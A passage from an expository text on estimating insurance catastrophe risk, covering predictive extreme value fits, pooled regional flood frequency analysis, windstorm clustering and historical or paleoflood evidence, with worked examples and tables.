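With 100 data points, this calibrating prior made the stated and actual probabilities nearly equal, but it did less well with 25. For a heavier-tailed GEV with ξ = 0.3, Jewson's reference charts show that a nominal 1-in-200 level has a true probability of about 1 in 100 under maximum likelihood and between 1 in 180 and 1 in 190 with the calibrating prior. The paper's conclusion gives these figures for a sample of 50, but its results section gives them for 85, so the correct sample size is unclear. Insurance companies fund Jewson's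 research, though anyone can repeat the simulations.

The correction can be large. Jewson and colleagues re-examined 122 years of annual maximum temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands. A GEV fitted by maximum likelihood put the return period of the 2018 heatwave at 90 years in the climate of 2022. Predictive versions of the three best models put it at 34 to 52 years.

Predictive levels are higher on average than the true return level, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an unbiased estimate of the 250-year loss. Jewson and colleagues reply that we can count how often losses exceed the stated levels but can never learn the true level. How often losses exceed the stated levels seems the better standard for an insurer that wants to limit how often its capital runs out.

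### European losses and deaths

Pacifici and colleagues applied the predictive approach to real losses. The largest 5% of losses made up 64% of the total, and the worst day, in Germany in July 2021, cost about €35 billion. Their average estimate of ξ for losses was 0.40 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.68). For deaths, they fitted a whole-number version of the GPD to the 67 days with the highest tolls and estimated ξ at 0.49 (interval 0.17 to 0.91). Both tails are clearly heavy, and the interval for deaths extends almost to 1, where the average death toll would become infinite.

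A credible interval gives the uncertainty about a loss level, and a predictive interval gives the range in which the next loss above that level will probably fall. For the loss that only 0.1% of recorded losses exceed, the credible interval is €12.5–33.2 billion, and the predictive interval for a loss beyond that level is €14.3–121.5 billion. Anyone planning for an actual disaster needs the predictive interval, because it includes the randomness of the event as well as the uncertainty of the estimate.

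That level is still far from a 250-year loss. The dataset has 2,341 daily losses in 44 years, or about 53 a year, so a loss that 0.1% of them exceed comes about once in 19 years. Putting the average estimates (σ = €1.9 billion, ξ = 0.40) and 118 exceedances in 44 years into the return-level formula gives a 250-year daily loss of about €61 billion. If ξ moves to the ends of its interval and σ stays fixed, the figure ranges from about €24 billion to €230 billion, even with almost five times as many exceedances as in the worked example. The low end is below the €35 billion that Germany has already lost in one day.

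Pacifici and colleagues also tested whether the loss process had changed over time. Estimates of ξ over a moving window showed no clear change, but the share of recorded losses that were extreme fell. They think better reporting of small and medium losses probably explains the fall, since the number of extreme losses per year stayed fairly stable. A version of the model that allows for the falling share gave a predictive interval of roughly €4–34 billion for an extreme loss in 2024. Two floods that year, in southern Germany ($5 billion) and in Valencia ($11 billion), fell inside the interval. This is weak support for the model, since the interval spans a factor of eight and there were only two events.

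### Causes of loss that the record does not contain

The main objection to this approach is that the theorems guarantee the form of the tail only in the limit, but real thresholds are finite. Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, criticise the "vanilla approach", which treats extremes as if they followed the limiting distribution exactly and so wrongly implies that the parameter estimates have no systematic error for large samples. At De Bilt, a normal distribution scored slightly better than the GEV on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, even though the data were annual maxima, which the GEV is meant to describe.

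A more serious problem arises when a different mechanism causes the largest losses. Suppose that ordinary storms produce losses with ξ = 0, as in the first column of the table, and that a city's flood defence has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, with a loss of at least $30 billion. The chance that fifty years of records contain no failure is 78%. An analyst with such a record would put the 250-year loss at about $6 billion. The true figure is at least $30 billion, because the annual probability of failure alone exceeds 1 in 250, or 0.4%. The fit would still look excellent. A predictive distribution would not correct the error, because it averages over the parameters of a single curve and losses from a failure follow a different one. The theorem may still hold above $30 billion, but the record has no data there.

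Statisticians reply that every method of extrapolation has this weakness, and that the alternatives are often worse. Fitting a lognormal curve to all the losses also assumes a form for the tail, and the many small losses determine the fitted tail. *Posterior propriety in Bayesian extreme value analyses using reference priors* (2015) describes the case for extreme value distributions modestly, as an "asymptotic justification for particular families of models". Padoan and Rizzelli proved that the predictive distribution converges to the true one as data accumulate, even though the GPD is only approximately right at any finite threshold. Their proof assumes that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones, so it answers the objection about finite thresholds but not the one about missing mechanisms.

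When the process is stable, the method can work very well. In a 2023 competition for extreme value statisticians, teams had to estimate a 200-year level from simulated environmental data for an invented country. Underestimates were penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates. *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes* (2023) reports an estimate of 198 from a Bayesian GPD fit. *Extreme Value Statistics for Analysing Simulated Environmental Extremes* (2023) gives the true value as 196.6. Each simulated year had 300 daily values, far more data than an insurer has on catastrophes.

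Raschke points out a trade-off between simple curves fitted to past losses and catastrophe models. The curves have few parameters and clear assumptions, but they are very uncertain far beyond the data and leave little room for other knowledge. Catastrophe models can include that knowledge, such as the height of a flood wall, but modellers often cannot put a standard error on the results. Some researchers therefore compare the two kinds of estimate. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) compares GPD fits with simulated weather extremes, and the section on synthetic hurricanes makes a similar comparison for storms.

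## Pooling many places: trading space for time

An insurer can make up for a short local record by using records from other places. Twenty river gauges with 50 years of data each provide 1,000 station-years, the total years of record across all sites. If floods on the twenty rivers followed the same pattern, those records would contain about four 1-in-250-year floods. Hydrologists call this approach regional frequency analysis. Basin-wide hurricane models also pool records, using storms that missed Miami to help estimate the ones that could hit it.

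### The index-flood method

A flow that is routine on a large river would be a disaster on a small one, so analysts cannot simply put all the floods in one list. The index-flood method assumes that floods at every site in a group have the same distribution apart from a scale factor:

Q_i(T) = m_i × x(T).

Here Q_i(T) is the T-year flood at site i. The index flood m_i is the mean or median of the site's annual maximum floods, and x(T) is the growth curve, which all the sites share. If a site's median flood is 100 cubic metres per second and the growth factor for 250 years is 3, its 250-year flood is 300 cubic metres per second.

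The statisticians J. R. M. Hosking and J. R. Wallis set out the standard procedure in the 1990s. The analyst first chooses sites that should flood in similar ways, judging by features such as rainfall and the size of the catchment (the land that drains to the gauge). The analyst then divides each site's floods by its index flood to put all the records on one scale.

Analysts next summarise each record by its L-moments, which are averages calculated from its values in order of size. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean. The second, λ₂, is half the expected difference between two values drawn at random. The third, λ₃, uses three values drawn at random and is one third of the expected value of the largest plus the smallest minus twice the middle one. It is positive when large values lie further from the middle than small ones do. Analysts mainly use two ratios: the L-CV, λ₂/λ₁, which measures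 relative spread, and the L-skewness, λ₃/λ₂.

Suppose five annual floods measure 80, 90, 100, 120 and 210. Their mean is 120. The ten possible pairs differ by 58 on average, so λ₂ is 29 and the L-CV is 0.24. The ten possible triples give λ₃ = 17 and an L-skewness of 0.59. Ordinary skewness cubes each value's distance from the mean, so one large flood can dominate the result. L-moments involve no squares or cubes, so a single extreme year affects them less.

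Before combining the sites, the analyst tests whether the group is homogeneous, meaning that the scaled distributions really are the same. *Fast and direct nonparametric procedures in the L-moment homogeneity test* (2016) describes Hosking and Wallis's test. It starts from V, the spread of the L-CVs across the sites. A computer then simulates many groups that are homogeneous by construction, with the same record lengths, and calculates V for each. The test statistic is

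H = (V − average simulated V) / (standard deviation of simulated V).

By convention, a group with H below 1 is homogeneous, one between 1 and 2 is possibly so, and one above 2 is not.

If the group passes, the analyst averages the L-moment ratios across the sites, giving longer records more weight, and fits one distribution to the averages. British hydrologists usually choose the generalized logistic distribution, whose growth curve, scaled by the median flood, is

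x(T) = 1 + (β/ξ)[(T − 1)^ξ − 1].

The shape parameter ξ equals the L-skewness, and β depends on both the L-skewness and the L-CV. For British rivers, the average L-CV is 0.2075 and the average L-skewness is 0.1834, which gives growth factors of 2.5 at 100 years, 3.0 at 250 years and 3.9 at 1,000 years. Multiplying a growth factor by a site's own index flood gives the flood at that site for the same return period. In a catastrophe model, these figures are part of the hazard component.

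### The UK Flood Estimation Handbook

*Statistical Procedures for Flood Frequency Estimation* (Robson and Reed, 1999) set out the statistical method of the Flood Estimation Handbook (FEH), and British engineers have used the handbook's pooled growth curves since then. A 2008 revision set a target of 500 station-years for each pooling group. *The FEH 2025 statistical method update* (Vesuviano and Griffin, 2025) raised the target to 800, or about eighteen gauges at the average record length of 45 years.

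The Handbook's software builds a separate group for each river by adding the most similar gauged catchments until the group reaches the target. It judges similarity on five descriptors: area, average annual rainfall, the effect of lakes and reservoirs, the extent of floodplain, and how readily the soil absorbs water. The target is a compromise between a small group, which gives a noisy curve, and a large one, which includes rivers that have little in common with the one of interest. UKCEH's *FEH statistical method* (2025), an earlier issue of the same report, reports tests of twenty targets from 100 to 2,000 station-years, of which 800 worked best.

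One test of pooling compared pooled growth factors with those fitted to each river's own record at 378 rural sites. The table shows the typical factor by which the two estimates differ, converted from the test's error measure.

| Source of the growth curve | Typical factor at 100 years | Typical factor at 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One average curve for the whole country | 1.33 | 1.58 |
| Average curves for fixed regions | 1.31 | 1.55 |
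| Pooling, 2008 method | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Regression on catchment descriptors | 1.29 | 1.53 |
| Pooling, 2025 method | 1.28 | 1.52 |

Carefully choosing similar rivers, instead of using one curve for the whole country, reduces the typical gap from the single-site estimates at 100 years only from 33% to 28%. The researchers also tuned the new method on the rivers they used to compare it, which slightly exaggerates its advantage. The single-site estimates are inexact too. At 1,000 years they extrapolate from a few decades of data, so even a perfect pooled curve would differ from them.

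The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, shows in its 2025 guidance how unreliable single-site curves can be. It drew four random samples of 33 years each from one known distribution and plotted them against the true curve. Only one sample followed the curve well, and an analyst might have been tempted to redraw the curve to fit the other three. The Agency therefore recommends relying on a single-site curve only for return periods up to half the length of the record, so estimating a 250-year flood this way would require 500 years of data. Where a gauge has at least eight good years, the Agency recommends pooling with extra weight on the site's own record.

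At a site with no gauge, analysts must also estimate the median flood, and this estimate causes most of the uncertainty. They predict it from catchment descriptors and correct it using the errors at the eight nearest gauges. *Uncertainty in FEH methods* (Griffin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical error at a factor of 1.39 for the 2-year flood, 1.46 for the 200-year flood and 1.53 for the 1,000-year flood. The 95% interval for the 200-year flood runs from about 0.47 to 2.13 times the estimate. If errors in the median flood and the growth curve are independent, error in the median flood accounts for about three quarters of the variance at 200 years.

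Even these intervals may be too narrow. The Environment Agency's table for the 2008 method gives a range of 0.45 to 2.23 times the estimate for a 100-year flood estimated without correction from nearby gauges. Hammond's 2021 study, which resampled the data and relied less on an assumed distribution, gave 0.39 to 2.58.

### Rainfall

The same approach works for rain. The index value is the median annual maximum rainfall over a given duration, such as one hour or one day, and a growth curve extends it to rarer storms. UKCEH fits rainfall models at the gauges and interpolates between them to cover the whole country. According to Griffin and colleagues, the typical error in the index value is 4% to 8%, compared with 43% for a median river flood predicted from catchment descriptors. The smaller error makes it much easier to scale a pooled rainfall curve to a place with no gauge.

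The Environment Agency gives a range of return periods of 2 to 10,000 years for the current rainfall model and 2 to 200 years for the pooled flood method. Analysts have applied the flood method up to 1,000 years. The rainfall model's wider range does not show that its rarest figures are accurate, and the Agency notes that no standard error is available for it. Analysts often estimate such errors by resampling the records, but Griffin and colleagues point out that this breaks the link between neighbouring gauges that recorded the same storm.

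### Why 1,000 station-years are not 1,000 years

One storm can produce the highest flood on record at dozens of gauges. Thornton (2016) added the floods of December 2015 to the records of 155 British stations. The estimated 100-year flood rose by 7% on average. The map of increases closely matched the area the storm had hit, so the 155 changes came largely from one spell of weather.

A standard formula for correlated data gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. If N gauges have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is the same as that of

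N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent gauges. For 20 gauges with an average correlation of 0.3, this gives 20/6.7, or about 3. With 50 years at each, the group has the information of about 150 independent years instead of 1,000. Adding gauges hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. A thousand gauges with the same correlation would still be worth only about 167 years.

The table compares three record lengths for the insurer in the extreme value example, where the true ξ was 0.3, assuming the formula also holds for estimates of ξ.

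| Independent years | 95% interval for ξ | 250-year loss ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (one site) | −0.2 to 0.8 | 4 to 61 |
| 150 (20 correlated sites) | 0.0 to 0.6 | 6 to 29 |
| 1,000 (20 independent sites) | 0.2 to 0.4 | 9 to 16 |

Pooling helps a good deal even when sites are correlated, but treating station-years as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

The formula is only a rough guide, partly because the correlation depends on which quantity the analyst averages. UKCEH estimated how the correlation between sampling errors at two British gauges varies with the distance between their catchments. At 50 kilometres, its equations give a correlation of about 0.22 for the L-CV and 0.09 for the L-skewness. Twenty gauges with 50 years of records each, all 50 kilometres apart, would be equivalent to about 190 independent years for the L-CV and 360 for the L-skewness.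 The Handbook's groups can include similar rivers at opposite ends of the country, which share fewer storms.

Two pairs of gauges can also have the same average correlation but differ in how often their extreme floods coincide. Suppose both pairs have a Kendall's tau of one third, a rank correlation that measures how often their floods rise and fall together. If the first pair follows a bivariate normal distribution, the chance that an extreme flood at one gauge coincides with an equally rare flood at the other falls towards zero as the floods get rarer. If the second pair follows a Gumbel copula, a formula that links the gauges more tightly in their extremes, that chance levels off at about 41%. *Dealing with seasonal variability and inter-site dependence in regional flood frequency analysis* (2017) uses copulas of this type to simulate groups of rivers. A group like the second pair holds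 less independent evidence about the tail than its average correlation suggests. An insurer with property along both rivers would also face larger losses, because the worst floods would tend to arrive together.

### Sites with their own causes of flooding

Pooling fails when a site's largest floods have a cause that the other sites lack. Suppose a bridge upstream of one gauge traps debris and gives way about once a century, sending down a flood three times the usual size. A 40-year record would probably contain no such flood. The group would then pass the homogeneity test, and the pooled curve would leave out the largest floods at that site.

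The test can also miss differences already present in the data. It compares only the L-CVs, although the L-skewness controls the tail. Two rivers could both have the British average L-CV but have L-skewnesses of 0.05 and 0.35. Their 250-year floods would then be 2.3 and 4.2 times their median floods. Pooling them equally gives a factor of 3.1, about a third too high for the first river and a quarter too low for the second. Differences are harder to detect in short records, which can differ widely by chance alone. Shared storms also hide differences, because they push the L-CVs at neighbouring gauges in the same direction. Lilienthal's dissertation develops a version of the test for skewed and correlated records.

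Choosing similar catchments does little to solve this problem. UKCEH found that catchment descriptors explain about 47% of the variation in L-CV between British rivers but only 4% of the variation in L-skewness. Much of the variation in L-skewness may be noise from short records, which averaging over many rivers would rightly reduce. It could also reflect real differences that the descriptors do not measure, which pooling would hide. The records are too short to show which explanation matters more.

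Hydrologists remove some unusual sites by hand. UKCEH excluded a limestone catchment whose floods bore no relation to its descriptors, and another that receives diverted floodwater. The Environment Agency warns against removing a site only because its statistics look odd, since the cause is often just an extreme flood that happens to be in its record. Discarding those sites would remove the rare events that the analyst pooled the data to find.

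Pooling can reveal a hidden cause of loss if several sites share it. One city's fifty-year record had a 78% chance of containing no failure of its flood defence. For 800 independent years of records from cities with similar defences, that chance is about 2%. If shared storms reduced the evidence to the equivalent of 150 independent years, the chance would be 47%.

### Letting the data decide how much to pool

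The index-flood method gives every site in a group the same growth curve, whereas a Bayesian hierarchical model lets the curves differ. It treats each site's ξ as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the records. Each site's estimate then falls between the estimate from its own record alone and the group average, closer to the average when the site's record is short or the sites seem alike.

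Suppose an insurer's fifty-year record gives ξ = 0.6 with a standard error of 0.26, and the group average is 0.2. If the true values of ξ vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1, the insurer's record gets 13% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the insurer's record gets 57% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.43. With the threshold and σ from the earlier example, the 250-year loss is about $10 billion in the first case and $17 billion in the second.

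The pooled estimate depends heavily on how much the sites differ, which is hard to estimate well from a few short records. The prior distribution for the spread between sites can therefore strongly affect the result. Researchers are still working on how to pool sites whose extremes are dependent. *Small area estimation of dependent extreme value indices* (2026) estimates the tail shapes of such sites with a technique that survey statisticians use for districts with few respondents.

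## Years with several catastrophes: estimating clustering

Fitted tails and pooled records estimate how bad a single event can be, but an insurer can also run short of capital when several moderate events happen in the same year. In the winter of 2013/14, the windstorm Christian cost insurers $1.38 billion, Xaver $0.96 billion, Dirk $0.47 billion and Tini $0.36 billion (Stephenson, Hunter and colleagues, 2018, *Towards a More Dynamical Paradigm for Natural Catastrophe Risk Modeling*). A reinsurance contract covering losses above $1.5 billion from any single storm would have paid nothing that winter, while one covering total losses above $1.5 billion would have paid about $1.7 billion.

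European windstorms come from extratropical cyclones, the large low-pressure systems of the middle latitudes. Dacre and Pinto, in *Serial clustering of extratropical cyclones*, use the term serial clustering for several cyclones passing over one place within a given time. Chance alone produces some runs of storms, so insurers need to know whether such runs are more common than a Poisson process would produce.

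### The dispersion statistic

In a Poisson process, the number of events in a year, N, has a variance equal to its mean. The dispersion statistic measures the departure from this:

φ = Var(N)/E(N) − 1.

It is zero for a Poisson process, positive when events cluster, and negative when they are more evenly spaced than chance would produce.

Modellers usually describe clustered counts with a negative binomial distribution, which arises when the event rate varies from year to year. Suppose each year's rate is the average rate λ times a random multiplier drawn from a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance τ. If events follow a Poisson process at that year's rate, the annual count has variance λ + τλ², and φ = τλ. With λ = 2 and τ = 0.5, the variance is 4, φ is 1, and the probability of n events in a year is (n + 1)/2^(n+2).

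| Events in the year | Poisson, variance 2 | Negative binomial, variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 25% |
| 1 or 2 | 54.1% | 43.75% |
| 3 to 5 | 30.7% | 25% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 6.25% |

Both distributions average two events a year, but the clustered one has more quiet years and more very busy ones. It has six or more events in about one year in 16, instead of one in 60. If every event cost $1 billion, the 1-in-250-year annual loss would be $10 billion instead of $7 billion.

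Clustering hardly changes the largest single loss of the year. Suppose one event in 500 exceeds a very large amount. The chance that a year contains at least one such event is 0.3992% in the Poisson case and 0.3988% in the clustered case. Clustering doesn't change the long-run number of these events but puts more of them in the same years, so slightly fewer years contain any. The effect is larger for common losses. A single loss with a return period of 2 years in the Poisson case has a return period of 2.2 years in the clustered case.

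### What fifty years can show

Estimating φ means estimating a variance, which takes more data than estimating a mean. For n years of Poisson counts, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)), or 0.2 for 50 years. So when the true value is zero, about 95% of 50-year records will give an estimate between −0.4 and 0.4.

An insurer whose record gives φ = 0.2 cannot tell whether its losses cluster, though clustering affects how much capital it needs. With an average of two events a year, a true φ of 0.2 would produce a year with six or more events about once in 37 years, compared with once in 60 for a Poisson process. Distinguishing such clustering from a Poisson process at the usual 95% level would take about 190 years of counts.

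Clustering is harder to detect in rarer events, because φ = τλ falls with the rate λ. With the multiplier in the table, φ is 1 for events that happen twice a year but only 0.1 for events that happen once in five years.

### European windstorms

Eight storms in the winter of 1989/90 cost insurers €10.5 billion. In December 1999, three more, Anatol, Lothar and Martin, cost them €10.7 billion, and Lothar and Martin struck 36 hours apart. *Serial Clustering of Extratropical Cyclones* (Mailier, Stephenson and colleagues, 2006) gives these figures and tests whether such series were more than coincidence.

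They tracked 48,818 cyclones over the Northern Hemisphere in 53 winters, from 1950 to 2003, using a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by feeding old observations into a modern weather model. They counted the cyclones that passed each point on a grid each month. φ was negative near the east coast of North America, where many Atlantic storms form, so cyclones came more regularly there than chance would produce. It was positive over the northeastern Atlantic and western Europe, and it exceeded 0.5 over the North Sea when they left out the weaker cyclones. The 318 monthly counts gave a standard error of about 0.08, so the North Sea value is well beyond what chance would produce. However, most of the cyclones did little damage, and insurers need to know how damaging storms cluster over whole years.

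Mailier and colleagues traced the clustering to shifts in the large-scale winds by relating the monthly storm counts to indices of pressure patterns. The best known of these patterns is the North Atlantic Oscillation, the contrast in pressure between Iceland and the Azores. Five patterns together largely explained the variation over western Europe, which the North Atlantic Oscillation alone did not. The team did not need to assume that one storm triggers the next. They compared the storms to buses that leave the depot at regular intervals but reach later stops in bunches because of traffic. The previous month's indices were of little use for predicting the next month's storms in Europe, so an insurer could not have used them to forecast a bad winter.

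Khare, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), mostly from RMS, studied damaging storms directly in *Modelling clustering of natural hazard phenomena*. Using 135 of the most intense European windstorms from 1972 to 2010, they found φ = 0.39 for the annual counts. They considered this strong evidence of clustering, but with 39 years of data the estimate is only about 1.7 standard errors above zero.

Their better argument comes from 1990, which had four severe storms (Daria, Herta, Vivian and Wiebke). In a Poisson simulation fitted to the data, a year whose fourth-worst storm was as severe as 1990's had a return period of more than 5,000 years. In a model with clustering, the return period was 500 to 1,000 years. The chance of such a year appearing in a 39-year record is therefore below 1% under the Poisson model and 4% to 8% under the clustered one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards clustering,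 because the team tuned the clustered model to the same 39 years and chose 1990 for being extreme.

### Whether the strongest storms cluster more

Stephenson and colleagues report that Vitolo and colleagues (2009) found that clustering increases with storm intensity, especially over northern Europe and Scandinavia. Results from later studies conflict, partly because the studies measure clustering differently. Even if swings in rate affect all storms equally, φ is lower for severe storms because they are rarer. Raschke (2015) therefore proposed dividing φ by the mean count to estimate τ, the variance of the rate multiplier.

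Cusack (2016), in *The observed clustering of damaging extratropical cyclones in Europe*, estimated τ from eight storm records, six of them longer than a century. Cusack, who worked at RMS, used storm deaths reported in *The Times*, Dutch wind measurements, and descriptions of damage from Czech and French archives. In the shortest record, 42 years long, the estimate at any single severity was compatible with a Poisson process. Leaving out the 1989/90 season sharply lowered the estimates for France and central Europe. The longer records gave lower values than the 42-year record for fairly common storms, but τ still rose with severity, up to storms that occur about once in 20 years.

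The Czech record shows how much the choice of measure matters. τ was 0.28 for storms that occur about every eight or nine months and 3.19 for severe storms that occur about once in nine years. Multiplying each τ by the annual rate of its storms gives almost the same φ, 0.39 and 0.36. The rate of severe storms must therefore vary much more relative to its average. The archives also describe more storms in later centuries, which Cusack attributes mainly to changes in how many documents survive. Such changes add variance to the counts just as clustering does. Cusack shortened the periods he used for this reason, but some of the effect may remain.

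Climate models can supply much longer samples than historical records. Raschke found that a single value of τ fitted storms with return periods from one to five years in a climate model simulation. Cusack took this as a failure of the model to reproduce the clustering in the historical records. By contrast, Pinto, Bellenbaum and colleagues (2013) analysed three reanalyses in *Serial clustering of extratropical cyclones over the North Atlantic and Europe*, and Cusack reads all three as showing that τ rises with severity. However, reanalyses of the same decades contain the same storms, so the three results are not independent. The evidence leans towards stronger clustering among severe storms, but it comes mostly from storms with return periods under 20 years.

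### Atlantic hurricane seasons

Hurricane seasons vary with ocean temperatures. Warm surface water in the tropical Atlantic feeds hurricanes, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, strengthens high-altitude winds over the Atlantic that pull developing storms apart. Swiss Re's sigma review *Natural catastrophes and man-made disasters in 2015* reports that El Niño contributed to unusually low storm activity in the North Atlantic that year. Such an influence is hard to detect from hurricane counts alone. About 1.7 hurricanes a year struck the continental United States from 1900 to 2017. If the rate were 1.2 in half of those years and 2.2 in the other half (made-up figures), φ would be 0.15, about one standard error above zero for a record of that length. An analyst who could tell the two halves apart from ocean temperatures would expect their average counts to differ by about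 four standard errors. Ocean temperatures also change slowly, so insurers can anticipate some of the variation before the season starts.

### Putting clustering into an event set

The usual way to add clustering to an event set is to let the rates of many storms rise and fall together. For each simulated year, the program draws one multiplier and applies it to the rates of every storm in a group. It then draws the number of storms from a Poisson distribution and picks individual storms in proportion to their rates. Khare and colleagues clustered only the storms above a severity threshold, about a fifth of those in the historical record, and left the rest as a Poisson process. They tried many combinations of threshold and τ until the simulated years matched the record in dispersion and in the sizes of the worst four storms of each year, and settled on τ = 1.5.

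One simpler scheme gives each storm in the event set its own negative binomial count, independent of the others. Stephenson and colleagues showed that if the model also allows for uncertainty in the damage each storm does, clustering disappears among the largest losses, where it matters most. Another simpler scheme draws one storm and then generates several losses from it. The same researchers criticised this as unphysical because real clusters consist of different storms.

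They also tested how much the design of the shared rates affects the tail. They built an artificial event set of 55,000 windstorms and simulated 100,000 years with each of five models. All five had the same average annual loss, and the four clustered ones had φ close to 0.3 for the count of all storms. The table gives the change in the 200-year total loss, the level Solvency 2 uses, and in the average total loss of the years that exceed it.

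| How rates vary between years | 200-year total | Average beyond the 200-year total |
|---|---|---|
| All rates rise and fall in proportion (two versions) | +1% | +3% |
| φ stays at 0.3 for storms of every size, rates switch between two levels | +17% | +19% |
| φ stays at 0.3 for storms of every size, rates follow a lognormal distribution | +33% | +50% |

In the first row, φ falls towards zero for the largest storms. Those storms largely determine the 200-year total, so clustering among the smaller ones adds little to it. In the other two rows, severe storms cluster too, and a year with many storms also has costlier ones. These two rows differ because the lognormal distribution occasionally produces a year with a very high rate, which the two-level version cannot. A 50-year record has too few extreme years to show which is closer to the truth.

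The dispute over the strongest storms is largely about which row applies. Raschke's constant τ corresponds to the first row, and the nearly constant φ of the Czech record to the other two. On this event set, the difference is up to about a third of the 200-year total.

A modeller can avoid choosing a formula for the rates by running a climate model for many years and drawing whole seasons of storms from it at random. Any link between the number of storms in a season and their strength then carries over into the simulated losses, but the climate model's errors do too. Stephenson and colleagues also note that such simulations are expensive and need ad hoc corrections for extreme events. Sampling historical seasons avoids the climate model's errors, but with 42 seasons on record, 1989/90 would come up once in 42 years on average and no simulated season would be worse.

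The effect on an insurer also depends on its reinsurance. Khare and colleagues simulated contracts that pay the part of each storm's loss between a lower and an upper limit. When the insurer could claim for any number of storms, clustering made the yearly payout more variable but didn't change its average. When the contract capped the year's payout at the amount of one full claim, clustering lowered the average payout, because more of the losses came after the cap had been reached. The insurer has to bear those losses itself.

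## Floods and storms before instruments: documents, sediments and flood marks

Clustering, like the shape of the tail, is hard to measure because instruments have recorded so few years. Evidence of earlier floods and coastal storms survives in water heights cut into the walls of houses, in chronicles that describe the damage, and in layers of sand and silt left by the water. Marks and chronicles can extend a 60-year record to several centuries, and sediments can extend it to thousands of years. The evidence is patchy, so the statistics have to allow for what is missing.

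### Traces and how researchers date them

A flood mark is a line or plaque on a building at the highest level the water reached, usually with the date beside it. Chronicles often give the exact day but seldom a height. Where nobody wrote anything down, hydrologists look for slackwater deposits, which are layers of fine sand and silt that floodwater drops where it stands almost still, for example in a cave or at the mouth of a side valley. The top of the layer gives a minimum for the water level. Large boulders give a rougher minimum, because only fast water can move them. Floating debris also scars trees on the bank, and the rings grown since give the year.

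Sediment is harder to date than a carved stone. Radiocarbon dating measures how much of the radioactive carbon in a buried leaf or twig has decayed; half of it decays in about 5,730 years. The plant may have died long before the flood buried it, so the layer may be younger than the date suggests. Luminescence dating estimates when sand grains were last exposed to daylight, and so dates the burial itself, but grains that travelled in muddy water may give too great an age. Researchers can date boulders by measuring the rare isotopes that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock. Hydrologists call floods known only from such natural traces paleofloods. *Historical and paleoflood analyses for probabilistic flood-hazard assessments* (Harden, Ryberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the US Geological Survey's (USGS) guidance on gathering and reviewing evidence of this kind.

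Dating errors of a few decades do less harm than one might expect, because the statistics depend mainly on the number of large floods and the length of the period, not on the exact years.

### From a water level to a flow

Riverbeds shift and people build on floodplains, so a flood that reached a windowsill in 1804 would reach a different height today. Hydrologists therefore convert the old level into a peak discharge, the volume of water passing per second, which they can compare across centuries. Many use Manning's equation:

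Q = A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2) / n.

Here A is the area of the river's cross-section at the peak, and R is that area divided by the length of bed and bank in contact with the water. S is the slope of the water surface, and n is a roughness coefficient, higher for hedges and boulders than for smooth gravel.

Roggenkamp and Herget (2014), in *Reconstructing Peak Discharges of Historic Floods of the River Ahr, Germany*, estimated the peak discharges of five floods on the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine. For the flood of June 1910 at the spa town of Neuenahr, they took the water level from photographs and divided the valley into strips, each with its own roughness. Some photographs showed people standing in almost still water between the houses, so they assumed the built-up strip carried no flow. The river channel, with a cross-section of 99 m² and a roughness of 0.045, carried an estimated 405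 m³/s, and the other strips brought the total to about 590 m³/s.

Roughness is the weak point in the estimate because nobody can measure it after the event. Plausible values for the channel ran from 0.038 to 0.053, which alone changes the estimated channel flow from about 480 to 340 m³/s. With the other strips included, the estimate for the whole river ranged from 470 to 750 m³/s.

The two researchers checked the method against gauge measurements of floods in 1984 and 1988, and its estimates were 5% to 7% too low. That is a good result, but both floods were below 200 m³/s, and the method is mainly used for floods several times larger.

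### The years without a flood

Suppose a house carries marks from two floods in 300 years. The 298 years without marks are also evidence, provided that someone would have cut a mark if the water had risen high enough. The perception threshold is the flow above which a flood would have left a trace that researchers can still find. A year without a trace could have had any flow below that threshold.

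Let F(x) be the probability that a year's largest flood is x or less, and f(x) the corresponding density. Suppose a river has s gauged years with peaks x₁ to x_s, and before them h years with threshold X₀. In k of those earlier years a flood exceeded the threshold, with estimated flows y₁ to y_k. The likelihood, which measures how probable all this evidence is for a given set of parameters, is

L = [f(x₁) × … × f(x_s)] × [f(y₁) × … × f(y_k)] × F(X₀)^(h − k).

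The first bracket is the ordinary likelihood of a gauged record. The second adds the known large floods, and the last term adds the years known only to lie below the threshold. If a flood's size is known only to lie between a and b, F(b) − F(a) replaces f(y). If the flood is known only to have passed the threshold, 1 − F(X₀) replaces f(y). When the threshold changed, for example because a town grew up beside the river, each period gets its own last term.

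The formula assumes that years are independent and that the threshold is correct. The analyst can choose the parameters that maximise L or average over all plausible ones, as in the section on extreme value theory.

### Sixty gauged years and 940 quiet ones

A river might have 60 years of gauge records with no flood above 500 m³/s, and sediments showing none in the 940 years before. By the 3/n rule, the gauge records alone put the 95% upper bound on such a flood's annual probability at 5%, or once in 20 years. The full 1,000 years lower the bound to 0.3%, or once in 333 years. Since that is rarer than once in 250 years, the 250-year flood is below 500 m³/s at 95% confidence.

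The quiet years also narrow the range of plausible tail shapes. Suppose floods exceed 100 m³/s once every two years, and the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ = 50 m³/s. The table compares the three tail shapes used earlier.

| Shape ξ | 250-year flood (m³/s) | Annual rate above 500 m³/s | Chance of none in 60 years | Chance of none in 940 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
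| 0 | 341 | 0.02% | 99% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 643 | 0.85% | 60% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 1,527 | 2.7% | 20% | Below one in a billion |

Sixty years without a large flood are compatible with all three shapes. The last column gives the factor F(X₀)^940 in the likelihood, which practically rules out the two heavier tails. With σ fixed at 50 m³/s, the largest ξ that passes a 95% test falls from about 0.9 to 0.16.

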